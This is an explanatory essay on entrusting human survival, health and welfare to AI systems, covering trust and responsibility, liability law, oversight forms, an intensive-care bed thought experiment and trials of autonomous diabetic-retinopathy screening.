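# Entrusting human survival, health and welfare to AI systems

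## What it means to entrust someone with survival, health or welfare

People leave much of the work of keeping them alive and well to others, such as doctors, pilots, schools and pension offices. Some of that work is now passing to artificial intelligence (AI), meaning machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. These systems help to read medical images. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, records in *AI and the Law* (2025) that by 2025 AI systems were also carrying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles without a human driver. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers ask how far people should entrust the care of human life to such systems, but they often use the same words in different senses. "Trust" and "responsibility" cause the most confusion, because a person can hand over one kind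 of responsibility while keeping another.

### Reliance, delegation and entrustment

Parents out for the evening depend on both the smoke alarm and the babysitter. The alarm sounds when smoke at its sensor passes a level the maker set in advance. The parents rely on it, meaning that they count on it to sound without supposing that it owes them anything. If it fails, they may be furious with the manufacturer, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by the alarm in the way they might feel betrayed by the babysitter. People can also merely rely on other people. The philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust* gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

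Suppose the parents ask the sitter to give the child one spoonful of medicine at eight o'clock. They have delegated a task. The sitter acts for them, and their instructions settle nearly everything. At eleven the child wakes with a fever and a rash, which the instructions don't cover, and the sitter has to choose between waiting, ringing the parents and ringing for an ambulance. The parents have now entrusted the child's health to the sitter, because they have handed over discretion about something that matters to them and depend on how the sitter uses it.

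The line between delegating a task and entrusting it is not sharp, because a delegated task tends to become an entrusted one when something happens that the instructions don't cover. One reader of Baier's article objected that a parent who sends a child to post a letter gives the child no discretion at all. Baier replied that surprises happen, and that on Inauguration Day in Washington the authorities had sealed the mailboxes. A child sent to post an important letter that day would have to decide what to do with it.

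In Baier's formula, A trusts B with some valued thing C, and C limits what B is trusted to do. A sitter who paints the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better has behaved in an untrustworthy way as a sitter, even if her motive was kind. Baier also thinks that real trust depends on the other party's good will, but entrustment need not, since parents can leave a child with a sitter they rather dislike because nobody else is free.

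Some AI systems combine features of the alarm and the sitter. For example, a nursery monitor might listen to a child's breathing and choose whether to do nothing, wake the parents or call an ambulance, by a method its maker cannot fully explain. The parents have given it a sitter's discretion, but they may well have bought it the way they bought the alarm, without asking for references or staying home for a trial evening.

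### The goods at stake

Baier argues that people entrust others with things they value, such as life, health and the well-being of their children, because nobody can look after all of them alone. Baier adds that anyone close enough to help is also close enough to do damage.

Survival means staying alive, whether for a patient on a ventilator or for humanity as a whole. Nobody can compensate the dead, so evidence that someone can be trusted with survival has to come before they are given responsibility for it. Health means the working of body and mind, including the prevention and treatment of illness. Many mistakes about health can be reversed if someone notices them early, so follow-up is nearly as important as the first decision. The welfare of a community means that its members have the income, food, housing and safety they need. Officials usually look after it by applying rules to thousands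 of households, so one bad rule can harm each household slightly without anyone seeing the pattern. No single resident can consent to a welfare system on behalf of the town, the way a patient can consent to an operation.

### Four kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to distinguish four senses of "responsible", which Karin Boxer discusses in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard because that was his job. He was responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it, though he maintained that the winter storms were responsible. The courts held him responsible, meaning that he was liable to punishment and had to pay. The fourth sense is capacity, since the doctors thought the captain sane enough to be responsible for what he did. Capacity affects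 who is fit to receive a responsibility, so it is covered below under standing. Any handover of responsibility also requires answerability, which Hart does not list separately. Being answerable means being open to a fair demand to explain and justify what one did.

Who or what caused an outcome is a fact about what happened, so it cannot be transferred. A storm or a program can cause a shipwreck as easily as a captain can. Handing over the work only changes who or what is likely to cause later outcomes.

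A role with duties can sometimes pass to another person, but delegating the work does not by itself transfer the duty. The leading English authority is the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson. The swimming teacher and the lifeguard worked for a contractor, so the council that ran the school argued that it was not liable for their negligence. Lord Sumption reasoned that a school takes on a positive duty to protect its pupils. It may get others to do the work, but "the duty itself remains the defendant's". Lawyers call this a non-delegable duty. It arises where the injured person is especially vulnerable, as patients and children are, was already in the defendant's care, and had no control over whether the defendant used its own staff or outsiders.

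When one person entrusts work to another, both have to answer for it. A babysitter must explain the evening to the parents, and the parents must still explain to a grandmother, or a court, why they chose that sitter. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes this process in three phases: one party gives an account, the other questions it, and a judgment follows, perhaps with a remedy. The paper argues that software should take part, and imagines an earthquake relief mission in which a robot delivers supplies hours late and its human operator asks why. The robot reports that it gave way to a casualty rescue and then met an obstacle missing from its map, and that a rule had barred it from requesting a new survey. The operator changes the rule. The robot's explanation is useful, and an alarm could not have provided it. But the operator is the one who can fix the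 arrangement, and who has to explain when their next order grounds several drones for lack of maintenance.

Liability to pay is the easiest of the four to transfer, because contracts and insurance exist to do this. Someone who owes a duty can hire a contractor to perform it and make the contractor promise to cover any loss, but the injured person can still claim against the one who owed the duty, a point Lord Sumption took from the Victorian judge Lord Blackburn. The arrangement also works only if whoever takes on the liability can pay. The Law Commission, quoted in Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025), warns of "liability gaps" in which no person or company is liable for what an AI system did. The moral counterpart is a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone ought to be responsible although nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

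### Three questions about standing

Standing means being the kind of thing that may properly receive a responsibility, which depends on whether it is competent, can owe a duty and is legally allowed to act. Medical schools have had to ask similar questions about people. Olle ten Cate's *Entrustment as Assessment*, a 2016 guide for those who train doctors, describes entrusting a trainee with a task as recognising an ability, a right and a duty to act. Each judgment covers one activity, such as a lumbar puncture in a child, and sets a level of supervision. At the first of five levels the trainee may only watch, at the third they act with a supervisor in the background, and at the fifth they supervise juniors. Moving up takes more than skill, and supervisors also look for integrity, reliability and humility. By humility, ten Cate means knowing one's limits and asking for help. *Entrustment and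 EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* proposes judging AI tools in a similar way before medical schools use them for work such as screening applications.

Competence, the ability to owe a duty and legal permission don't always go together. A surgeon whose licence has lapsed may be highly competent and able to owe a duty, but the law still forbids the operation. A company has no conscience, but the law lets it owe duties and pay damages. An AI system might outperform most doctors at a task but have no legal duties because, as the Law Commission notes, AI has no legal personality. A lift may need a certificate before it carries passengers, but the certificate gives it no obligations. Philosophers disagree about whether software could owe a moral duty. Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, finds that our dealings with autonomous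 systems involve more than reliance, while Trufanova (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Responsibility as the Key Issues of the AI Application*, denies that anyone can delegate responsibility to them.

### Forms of oversight

Closer supervision leaves less room for discretion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* observes that, perhaps past some threshold, the more we monitor and constrain someone, the less we trust them. Parents who watch the sitter on camera all evening have entrusted little to the sitter. The four main forms of AI oversight leave the system with very different amounts of discretion.

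Under prior approval, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. For example, a doctor signs every prescription that the software drafts. In theory this gives the most protection, but it depends on the doctor checking each prescription. People tend to accept a machine's output even when they should have noticed that it was wrong, which is called automation bias. A system without prior approval is autonomous, meaning that its output takes effect without a person approving that particular case.

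Review by sampling means checking some decisions after they are made, as when an auditor reopens one benefit claim in fifty. It measures the system's performance, but it comes too late for the person whose case was decided, and it is poor at catching rare errors. If a system makes a dangerous mistake in a fraction *p* of cases, a reviewer who checks *n* random cases has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of finding at least one. For a mistake that happens once in a thousand cases, checking 500 gives a chance of about 39%. A 95% chance requires checking roughly 3,000, assuming the reviewer recognises the mistake when they see it.

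In escalation, the system passes a case to a person because a rule requires it or because the system is uncertain. For example, a program that cannot classify a scan sends it to a radiologist. Escalation is the machine version of ten Cate's humility and has the same weakness, because a program that confidently misclassifies a scan does not send it to the radiologist.

The power to stop lets someone switch the system off, as when a hospital suspends a dosing tool on every ward after two overdoses. Switching it off limits the damage, provided somebody notices the problem in time and the wards have another way to work out doses.

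### Forms of liability

The law has several ways of deciding who pays after harm. The names vary between countries, and the categories overlap.

| Form | Who pays, and when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anyone who owed a duty of care, fell below the standard and so caused foreseeable harm | A sitter leaves a toddler alone in the bath |
| Malpractice | A professional whose care fell below the profession's accepted standard | A doctor prescribes penicillin without checking for an allergy |
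| Strict liability | Whoever the law makes answerable for a risk, careful or not | A landowner's reservoir bursts into a neighbour's mine |
| Product liability | The maker of a defective product, in many systems without proof of carelessness | A smoke alarm leaves the factory with a dead sensor |
| Employer's liability for staff | The employer, for wrongs that staff commit in their work | An agency pays because its sitter fell asleep |
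| Insurance | The insurer, up to the limits of the policy | The agency's insurer pays the family |

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement on how these rules apply to AI, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The Taskforce is an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, and its statement does not bind the courts. Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind the statement, reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (2026) its conclusion that ordinary negligence law can handle most cases. Careless users are likely to be liable, and so are developers of narrowly targeted applications. A company that makes a general-purpose model will mostly escape liability for uses it could not foresee. Professionals such as doctors could be negligent for using an unsuitable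 tool, and also for ignoring one that competent colleagues would have used.

In Britain, strict product liability lets people claim for a defect without proving carelessness. It covers AI built into a physical object, but probably not software alone. Parents could therefore claim under this rule for a defective nursery monitor sold as a device, but probably not for the same program downloaded to a phone.

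The employer's rule also leaves a gap, because an employer is liable for the wrongs of another legal person, and an AI system is not one. The rule still covers an employee's careless use of the system. Non-delegable duties may fill part of the gap. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce thinks a hospital that owes its patients such a duty is likely to be liable for harm by AI even if the hospital was not negligent in allowing its use. That seems right in principle, but it goes further than *Woodland*, which required that the outsider doing the work had been negligent, and it is not obvious what negligence by a program would be. Whittaker notes that very few AI liability cases have reached the courts.

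Insurance often determines whether a victim receives any money, though it does not determine who was at fault. The Law Commission points out that legal uncertainty can make insurance hard to get, and that injured people may then go without help or need publicly funded help.

### Five questions for every case

Anyone who proposes to entrust an AI system with someone's life, health or welfare should be able to answer the same five questions that sensible parents answer, mostly without noticing, before they go out.

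1. Who hands over what? The parents hand over the child's care until midnight, and not the colour of the nursery.
2. With whose consent? The parents agree and the child has no say. Those who choose an AI system are often not those who will bear its mistakes.
3. On what evidence? For a sitter, references and a trial evening may do. For an AI system the equivalent is assurance: the evidence and argument that it is safe enough for a stated use.
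4. Under whose supervision? Someone must have the time, the knowledge and the authority to step in. A telephone number is no use if the parents are on a plane.
5. Who answers for harm? The person who must explain and the one who must pay may be different, and a family with an insurer's cheque may still be waiting to hear what happened.

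## Whether a machine can be trusted or owe a duty

Parents who ask who will be responsible if their child is harmed assume that a babysitter can owe them a duty. Philosophers disagree about whether software could owe anyone a duty or deserve anyone's trust. Most of the dispute is about five arguments, three against letting AI make life-and-death decisions and two in favour. The arguments are easier to judge when all five are applied to one invented case.

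### The last intensive-care bed

A hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. Omar is 34 and has sepsis. Joan is 68 and has severe pneumonia. A program uses their records to estimate each patient's chance of survival with and without the bed.

| Patient | Survival with the bed | Survival without it | Gain from the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar, 34 | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
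| Joan, 68 | 60% | 25% | 35 points |

The hospital has set the program to save as many lives as possible, so the program assigns the bed to Joan, who gains more from it. No doctor has to approve. Omar stays on an ordinary ward and dies before morning.

If the estimates were right, this was bad luck. Giving Joan the bed meant 0.65 expected deaths, against 0.85 if Omar had got it, but Omar still had a one-in-four chance of dying on the ward. The estimates could also have been wrong if the program learned from old records in which staff rushed young ward patients to intensive care as soon as they got worse. Most of those patients lived, so the program would have learned that ordinary wards are safe for the young. If Omar's real chance of surviving on the ward was only 40%, the bed should have gone to him.

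### Trust and reliance

The best-known argument against trusting machines is short.

1. Trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, or on their commitment to do what they ought to do.
2. An AI system has no goodwill and cannot commit itself to anything.
3. So people can rely on an AI system, but they cannot trust it.

The link between trust and goodwill comes largely from Baier, who holds that trusting people means accepting that they could show you ill will but not expecting them to. People can still rely on others after they stop trusting them. After a poisoning scare, for example, shoppers may keep buying food from the same shop because they count on the new security guards to deter poisoners.

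*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) applies the argument to medicine. When a man in chronic pain goes back to the doctor who has treated him for fifteen years, he expects her to care what happens to him, and his trust puts her under an obligation. Hatherley thinks a program can have neither that motive nor that obligation. If it missed a diagnosis and the patient died, it would be odd to blame the program, and people would hold its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital responsible.

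Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches the same conclusion by asking whether people could properly feel betrayed by AI, as they could by a babysitter but not by a smoke alarm. Some theorists count any confident prediction about someone's behaviour as trust, and by that standard people can trust AI. Ryan replies with the case of a sexist employer who treats women well only because he fears legal sanctions. His female employees can confidently predict his behaviour, but they don't trust him, so the theory must be describing reliance rather than trust.

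Ryan's test gives a plausible result in the hospital case. If Omar's family found out about the misleading records, they might well feel betrayed by the hospital that put the program in charge, rather than by the program.

One objection is that people often talk about trusting machines. *Trustworthy AI* (2024), a reply to critics, gives the example of a driver who trusts a well-maintained car and distrusts the neighbour's old wreck. If such talk is a mistake, the critics need to explain why. Giubilini, in *It is not about AI, it is about humans*, suggests that people half treat their cars as persons, and would not say that they trust the bus. That isn't very convincing, since plenty of passengers say they don't trust the bus. Mainz argues against Hatherley that at least one philosophical account of trust allows for trustworthy medical AI. *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) describes one such account,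 by Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp. On their view, a thing is trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to meet its obligations, and an AI system's obligations come from its function. Goodwill makes something more trustworthy, but isn't required.

Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, replies with a fuller account of who owes what. On this account, a doctor trusts a program when she lets it answer a question she used to answer by her own judgment, because she expects it to do what it is for. She need not imagine that it wishes her well. But her expectation is more than a forecast, because a program for predicting readmissions ought to predict them well, just as a clock ought to keep time. Handing over her discretion therefore creates an obligation to her. The program is "the object, but not the bearer" of that obligation, which falls on the people who built and installed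 it. She has probably never met them, but Nickel points out that people stuck at home also come to trust whoever delivers their parcels, without knowing whether it is one courier or several.

Nickel offers four questions for deciding whether such trust is sound, and they work well on the hospital bed.

- Over what question does the doctor give the program discretion? This one settles both who would gain more from the bed and who should get it, and only the former is a medical question.
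- Are there good reasons for doing so? There may be, if the program predicts survival better than the night staff.
- Does the doctor know those reasons? She doesn't if managers have quietly set the program to avoid long and expensive stays as well.
- Does the discretion have proper limits? A program that the hospital tested on pneumonia and sepsis might drift into deciding about strokes.

An expert panel on health care gave much the same definition in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025), which describes trust as giving an AI system discretionary power over a specific task. The panel also thought trust leaves people open to betrayal, so it evidently considered the two ideas compatible.

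Ryan does not object to trusting the people behind a machine. Users of the auction site eBay rely on its algorithms and trust the company, and patients seem to think similarly. Interviews for *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* (2025) found that trust in the tools depended on earlier good care and on professionals who would be accountable. One man explained his confidence by describing his hernia operation, his new knee joint and his shoulder. But Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) note in *Beyond Abstract Compliance* that people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may be rational to distrust AI that meets every formal standard. Asking them for trust can make things worse, as *Before and beyond trust* argues, citing care.data, an abandoned scheme to pool English patients' medical records.

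Nickel and Ryan disagree more about the word "trust" than about Omar, since both put the obligation to him on people. The hospital still owes him whatever it owed him before it installed the program. But the argument doesn't show that the program is bad at its job or that the law should forbid it. Hatherley accepts that AI can be reliable, and the law allows implanted defibrillators, which have no goodwill and shock a failing heart without waiting for anyone's approval.

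### The responsibility gap

If people have to answer for what a program does, somebody must be in a position to answer. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias doubts that there will always be such a person.

1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody has enough control over a learning machine, or can foresee what it will do.
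3. The machine is not responsible either.
4. So learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible.

The manufacturer or operator of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, so people hold them responsible for the results. Matthias argues that no one can make such predictions about neural networks and other learning systems, even in principle, so it is unjust to blame the manufacturer or operator. Society can either give up these machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or face a gap in which no one can justly be held responsible for what they do. Omar's death from a wrong estimate looks like an example. No programmer wrote a rule that young patients are safe on a ward. The night doctor never saw the estimate, and the hospital bought a product that had passed its tests.

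Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts the replies into those that deny such gaps, those that accept them calmly and those that treat them as a serious problem. Daniel Tigard denies them in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, which presents moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can extend to new technology. Kiener (2025) thinks the real difficulty is an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the same harm. That is easy to believe in Omar's case, since the developers could have checked what happened to the young ward patients in the old records, and the hospital could have run the program alongside its doctors for some months before letting it assign beds.

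Matthias's argument is weakest on foresight. Nobody could have known that the program would misjudge Omar that night, but everyone involved knew that it would misjudge somebody, and they chose to run it without a doctor's approval. A bus company that skips its brake checks can't predict which bus will crash, and nobody thinks this excuses the company. Ryan likewise finds it absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car made its own decision. If everyone took every reasonable precaution, perhaps nobody is to blame for Omar's death. The same is true when a careful doctor's reasonable estimate turns out to be wrong.

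Trufanova quotes the philosopher Luciano Floridi's warning that responsibility shared among many people easily becomes nobody's. The developers can blame the hospital's testing, the hospital can blame the developers' data, and Omar's family may give up before the dispute is settled.

John Danaher accepts that there are responsibility gaps and welcomes some of them. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) starts from the idea that moral choices are often tragic, because no option satisfies every claim. Omar and Joan both have a claim to the bed. A doctor who has to choose between them can live with the choice, persuade herself that it wasn't tragic, or pass it to a colleague who then has to live with it. Passing it to a machine causes less distress, because the machine won't suffer over the choice.

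That is attractive where the estimates were right and Omar was unlucky, but it helps the doctor more than the family. According to a review in Jotwell, Danaher distinguishes several kinds of gap, including the lack of anyone to give a public account of the harm. Omar's parents could agree that no doctor needs to feel guilty and still want that account. The tragic choice also remains, because somebody at the hospital made it months earlier for every pair of future patients by deciding what the program should count.

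Even an excellent program sometimes fails, so a gap in blame would not show that the program was incompetent. The gap also would not cancel the hospital's duty to look after Omar, which existed before anything went wrong. It matters mainly for the law, where lawmakers can refuse permission until somebody accepts strict liability for any harm.

### A decision by someone who grasps the stakes

Christine Susienka objects to handing over grave decisions even when the program gets every one of them right.

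1. Doctors owe their patients recognition respect, which is the respect due to anyone simply as a human moral agent.
2. When a decision is grave, that respect requires someone who grasps what it means for this particular patient and makes the decision their own.
3. An AI system cannot do this, and a doctor who merely passes on its output doesn't do it.
4. So leaving a grave decision to AI wrongs the patient, even if the decision is correct.

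Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), also applies the argument to judges, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect. Anyone who makes a life-changing decision about another person ought to feel its moral weight. Susienka argues that software can't bear this weight because it lacks self-consciousness and emotion and doesn't share human vulnerability. People who hand over such decisions also lose the habit of taking responsibility for one another.

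Susienka doubts that giving a human supervisor the power to override the program would solve the problem, because few supervisors would dare to override it. She quotes Karen Yeung's warning, in a 2019 report for the Council of Europe, that such people can become "moral crumple zones", blamed for a system they only partly control.

Susienka overstates one part of the argument by complaining that software judges people by statistics about others like them, and that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case". A doctor who thinks that Omar will last the night is also drawing on earlier patients, only fewer of them and from memory. If Omar's chance of surviving on the ward really is 75%, that is a strong reason for giving the bed to Joan. A doctor may notice something that isn't in the record. Trufanova thinks that human experts can use empathy and their own experience to see features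 of a case that an artificial system cannot take into account. That is a claim about competence, and hospitals can test it by comparing results.

The rest of the argument is harder to dismiss. The hospital might tell Omar's parents that the system allocated the bed to someone else, and that nobody in the building made the decision. Most parents would then feel that the hospital had failed their son in some way, even if they accepted the figures. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, raise a similar worry about AI as a gatekeeper to treatment. They think such opaque systems raise questions of fair procedure and respect for persons, although they also expect patients to benefit from more efficient allocation.

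The best reply is that the alternative may be no care. If one junior doctor is covering sixty patients, insisting on a human decision could leave the bed empty for an hour while Omar and Joan both get worse. They would probably give up some recognition to save that hour. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option, and that people with experience of biased officials might prefer it. She is mainly concerned with decisions that leave time to think, unlike those of a driverless car, and the decision about the bed falls somewhere in between.

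Susienka answers that using AI to cover for missing staff gives a hospital less reason to hire and train people. The lack of an alternative can then become permanent. A hospital that has to use the program tonight could still have a senior doctor review the decision in the morning, either stand by it or admit that it was wrong, and tell the family in person. This would come too late to give Omar what Susienka thinks he deserved, but it would be much better than a letter.

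If Susienka is right, the duty belongs to the doctor, and a program could not take it over however competent it became. In law, the argument supports a right to have a human decide some matters, and she would let the public settle which ones. Welfare payments raise the separate question of whether a computer can make a legal decision at all.

### Machines and companies

Nobody expects a company to lie awake over its decisions, but companies owe duties all the same. Perhaps machines could too.

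1. Companies have no feelings of their own, but they owe duties, and people rightly hold them responsible.
2. They can owe duties because they pursue goals, control what they do and can take account of moral reasons.
3. An AI system could do all of this.
4. So an AI system could owe duties without having feelings.

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders made an early case for what they called "mind-less morality" in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They define an agent as something that responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so. They count an agent as moral if it can do good or harm, but they distinguish being a moral agent from being responsible. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a lost child is the source of a good deed, though nobody thinks it has fulfilled a responsibility. Similarly, the program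 could be the source of a wrong done to Omar. That is closer to Hart's point that a storm can be responsible for a shipwreck than to the idea that the program owed Omar anything.

Christian List goes further in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), tentatively concluding that AI systems could qualify as responsible moral agents under certain conditions. He reasons from companies and other organised groups, which already act without being human. He also proposes that regulators permit an autonomous system in high-stakes uses only if its makers have engineered it to function as a moral agent, or if somebody has taken on liability for it. The bed program only ranks patients by expected gain, so somebody would need to take on liability for it.

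The usual objection to the idea that a machine can owe a duty is that nobody can make it suffer a sanction. A fine hurts a company's shareholders and may lead to its managers losing their jobs. Floridi and Sanders suggest that people could instead modify a harmful program, disconnect it from the network or delete it. These measures protect future patients, but there is no reason to think that the program would suffer from them.

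This is a serious objection to making a program liable, because liability exists partly to deter people and compensate victims. It is a weaker objection to the idea that a program can owe a duty, because even a dying man with no money or reputation to lose has a duty not to poison his neighbours' well.

A more important difference between companies and programs is that companies have people in them. If the hospital owes Omar's parents an apology, someone there can recognise this, write the letter and mean it. It is far from clear that anything in the bed program could recognise a duty. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, argues that good behaviour is not enough for trustworthy agency, which also requires intentional action and an understanding of the norms that govern it. Sifakis treats accountability as a separate question for institutions. The comparison with companies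 shows that a lack of feelings need not rule out duties, but it doesn't show that any existing system meets the other requirements for having them.

Whether the program itself can owe a duty matters very little to Omar's family, because the hospital already owes that duty. A second duty-holder would help them only if it came with money to compensate them. The law could create one, as it did with companies, and in 2017 the European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic personhood" for robots. But giving the program legal standing would not make it better at choosing between patients, or show that it owed them anything morally.

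### The argument from lives saved

Keeping the decision with doctors may seem like the cautious choice, but it costs lives if the doctors are worse at it.

1. A hospital ought not to assign beds in a way that costs lives when it could use a better way.
2. An AI system would assign them better than doctors do.
3. So keeping the task from the AI system is itself a wrong.

Suppose that in a hundred contests for a last bed, doctors pick the patient with more to gain eighty times and the program does so ninety times. Suppose also that the right choice adds an average of 0.2 to the expected number of survivors. The program's ten extra right choices then save about two lives, or about a hundred in a country with five thousand such contests a year. Omar's parents may be able to say that their son would have lived if a doctor had decided. When doctors decide, other parents could say the same about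 the program, but they will never find out that it would have saved their child.

Hatherley quotes the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, who defend a similar duty for individual doctors. They argue that a practitioner who knows of a more accurate and reliable source should treat it as an expert and adjust her own verdicts to match. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes a similar view, that a professional could be negligent for ignoring a suitable tool.

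The strongest reply is that better predictions don't settle what to do with them. Suppose that Omar, if he survives, can expect another 50 years and Joan another 15. Multiplying these years by how much the bed raises each patient's chance of survival gives a gain of 7.5 expected years of life if Omar gets it and 5.25 if Joan does. So with the same accurate estimates, the hospital would give the bed to Joan if it counts lives and to Omar if it counts years. No program can be more accurate than the doctors about whether to count lives or years, because there is no record of right answers to check it against. Susienka makes a related point about credit scoring. A bank may prefer a system that rejects some good borrowers as long as it avoids the bad ones, and that preference is a choice about values.

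Under this argument, the hospital may have a duty to use the program's estimates, but people still have to choose what the program should aim at. Whether a doctor should also approve each decision depends on what happens when doctors override the program. If their changes mostly make outcomes worse, requiring approval also leads to deaths.

Some harms would not show up in a comparison of a hundred cases. Nickel lists the loss of skill among the risks of giving AI too much discretion, and doctors who no longer assign beds may fail to notice when the program starts doing it badly. Sparrow and Hatherley warn that AI could introduce single points of failure into health care. A program running in forty hospitals can make the same mistake in all of them, whereas doctors' mistakes vary. If the program had learned that ordinary wards are safe for the young, other young patients would die on them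 as Omar did.

If the program really is better after all this, the hospital has a duty to use it, though the program itself still has no duty to anyone. But a moral duty to use the program would not make its use lawful. In a country that reserves such decisions for doctors, the hospital would have to press lawmakers to change the law, and those who refused would bear much of the responsibility for the hundred deaths a year.

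## Diagnosis by AI alone and under a doctor's supervision

A hospital can have a duty to use a program only if the program is better than its staff. Researchers have tested this most in diagnosis, where they can compare a program's diagnoses with the results of a better test or with what later happened to the patients. In a few narrow areas, regulators already let AI diagnose people without a doctor's approval. Elsewhere, a doctor usually stays in charge and can overrule the program. The trials suggest that whether this is safer depends a great deal on the doctor and on how good the program is.

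### The first autonomous diagnosis

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine, a program called IDx-DR that is now sold as LumineticsCore. The program looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. Doctors can treat it best if they find it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should.

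The examination takes place at an ordinary primary care clinic, where a staff member with about four hours of training takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks within seconds whether the pictures are sharp and show the right part of the retina. If not, the staff member tries again, and after three failures the system recommends drops to widen the pupil. A second algorithm looks for signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines its findings into a single result. Patients with more than mild disease should see an eye specialist, and the others should be tested again in a year. According to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, the result goes straight into the patient's health record, and no specialist has to read the images.

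The clinic gives the program very little discretion. The FDA authorised it to answer only one question, in adults aged 22 or over who have not already been diagnosed with the disease. The company froze the software before its main trial, so it could not keep learning from new patients in untested ways.

That trial, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the program, but an outside reading centre in Wisconsin supplied the diagnoses used to judge it. Without using the program, the centre graded pictures taken by expert photographers, which covered more than twice as much of each retina as the images given to the program. Among the 819 people with complete results, the program flagged 87.2% of those with the disease (its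 sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). These figures exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5%, which the company had discussed with the FDA.

Forty patients never got a complete grading from the reading centre. If the program had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. That assumption is extreme, but it gives an idea of how much the missing results could matter.

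### What the rates mean for 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes take the test and 200 of them have more than mild disease, which is close to the proportion in the trial.

| | Program flags | Program clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 174 | 26 | 200 |
| No disease | 74 | 726 | 800 |
| Total | 248 | 752 | 1,000 |

About 30% of the people whom the program flags don't have the disease. They lose some time and probably worry, but the specialist will discover the error before treating them. The 26 people whom the program wrongly clears are in more danger, because nobody else looks at their photographs. A patient who gets a clear result still has about a 1 in 29 chance of having the disease.

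Most of the missed cases are probably milder. The program flagged all 16 people in the trial with the most advanced form, in which fragile new blood vessels grow in the eye. When Abràmoff and colleagues checked for disease with a more sensitive scan as well as the photographs, they found that the program had flagged 47 of the 51 people whose sight was at risk. Another test a year later gives the clinic a second chance to catch a missed case, though the same program may well miss the same eye again.

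The results also depend on how common the disease is among the patients tested. At a clinic where only 50 patients in 1,000 have the disease, the program would find 44 of them and wrongly flag 88 others. Two thirds of its referrals would be unnecessary, even though its sensitivity and specificity had not changed.

Comparing the program with specialists is harder. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found 33%, 34% or 73% of cases. At the highest of these rates, specialists would find 73 cases if half of the 200 patients went to their eye examinations. A program that tested everyone at the clinic would find 174, but if only half of the flagged patients then saw a specialist, only 87 would benefit. The program's advantage comes mostly from reaching people who would otherwise have no examination, and a clinic that doesn't follow up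 its referrals can lose nearly all of it.

The program also can't do everything a specialist does. Eleven people in the trial had a sign that can indicate glaucoma, and the program did not flag six of them because it wasn't designed to detect glaucoma. But a patient who hears that the eye test was clear could easily think it covered the whole eye.

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, reports that the manufacturer accepts liability for the program's errors by contract, in place of the clinicians, and calls the arrangement exceptional. It makes sense here because the family doctor has not read the photographs and in most cases lacks the skill to do so. It is also close to what Christian List proposed for high-stakes systems that are not moral agents. The contract can hardly cover the clinic's own negligence, though, such as forgetting to refer a patient the program has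 flagged.

### Autonomous systems since 2018

The FDA cleared another eye-screening program, EyeArt, in 2020. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of another, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes how the maker of IDx-DR tested a version for a cheaper handheld camera. In Europe, the Lithuanian program ChestLink was certified in 2022 to report on chest X-rays without a radiologist if it finds nothing abnormal.

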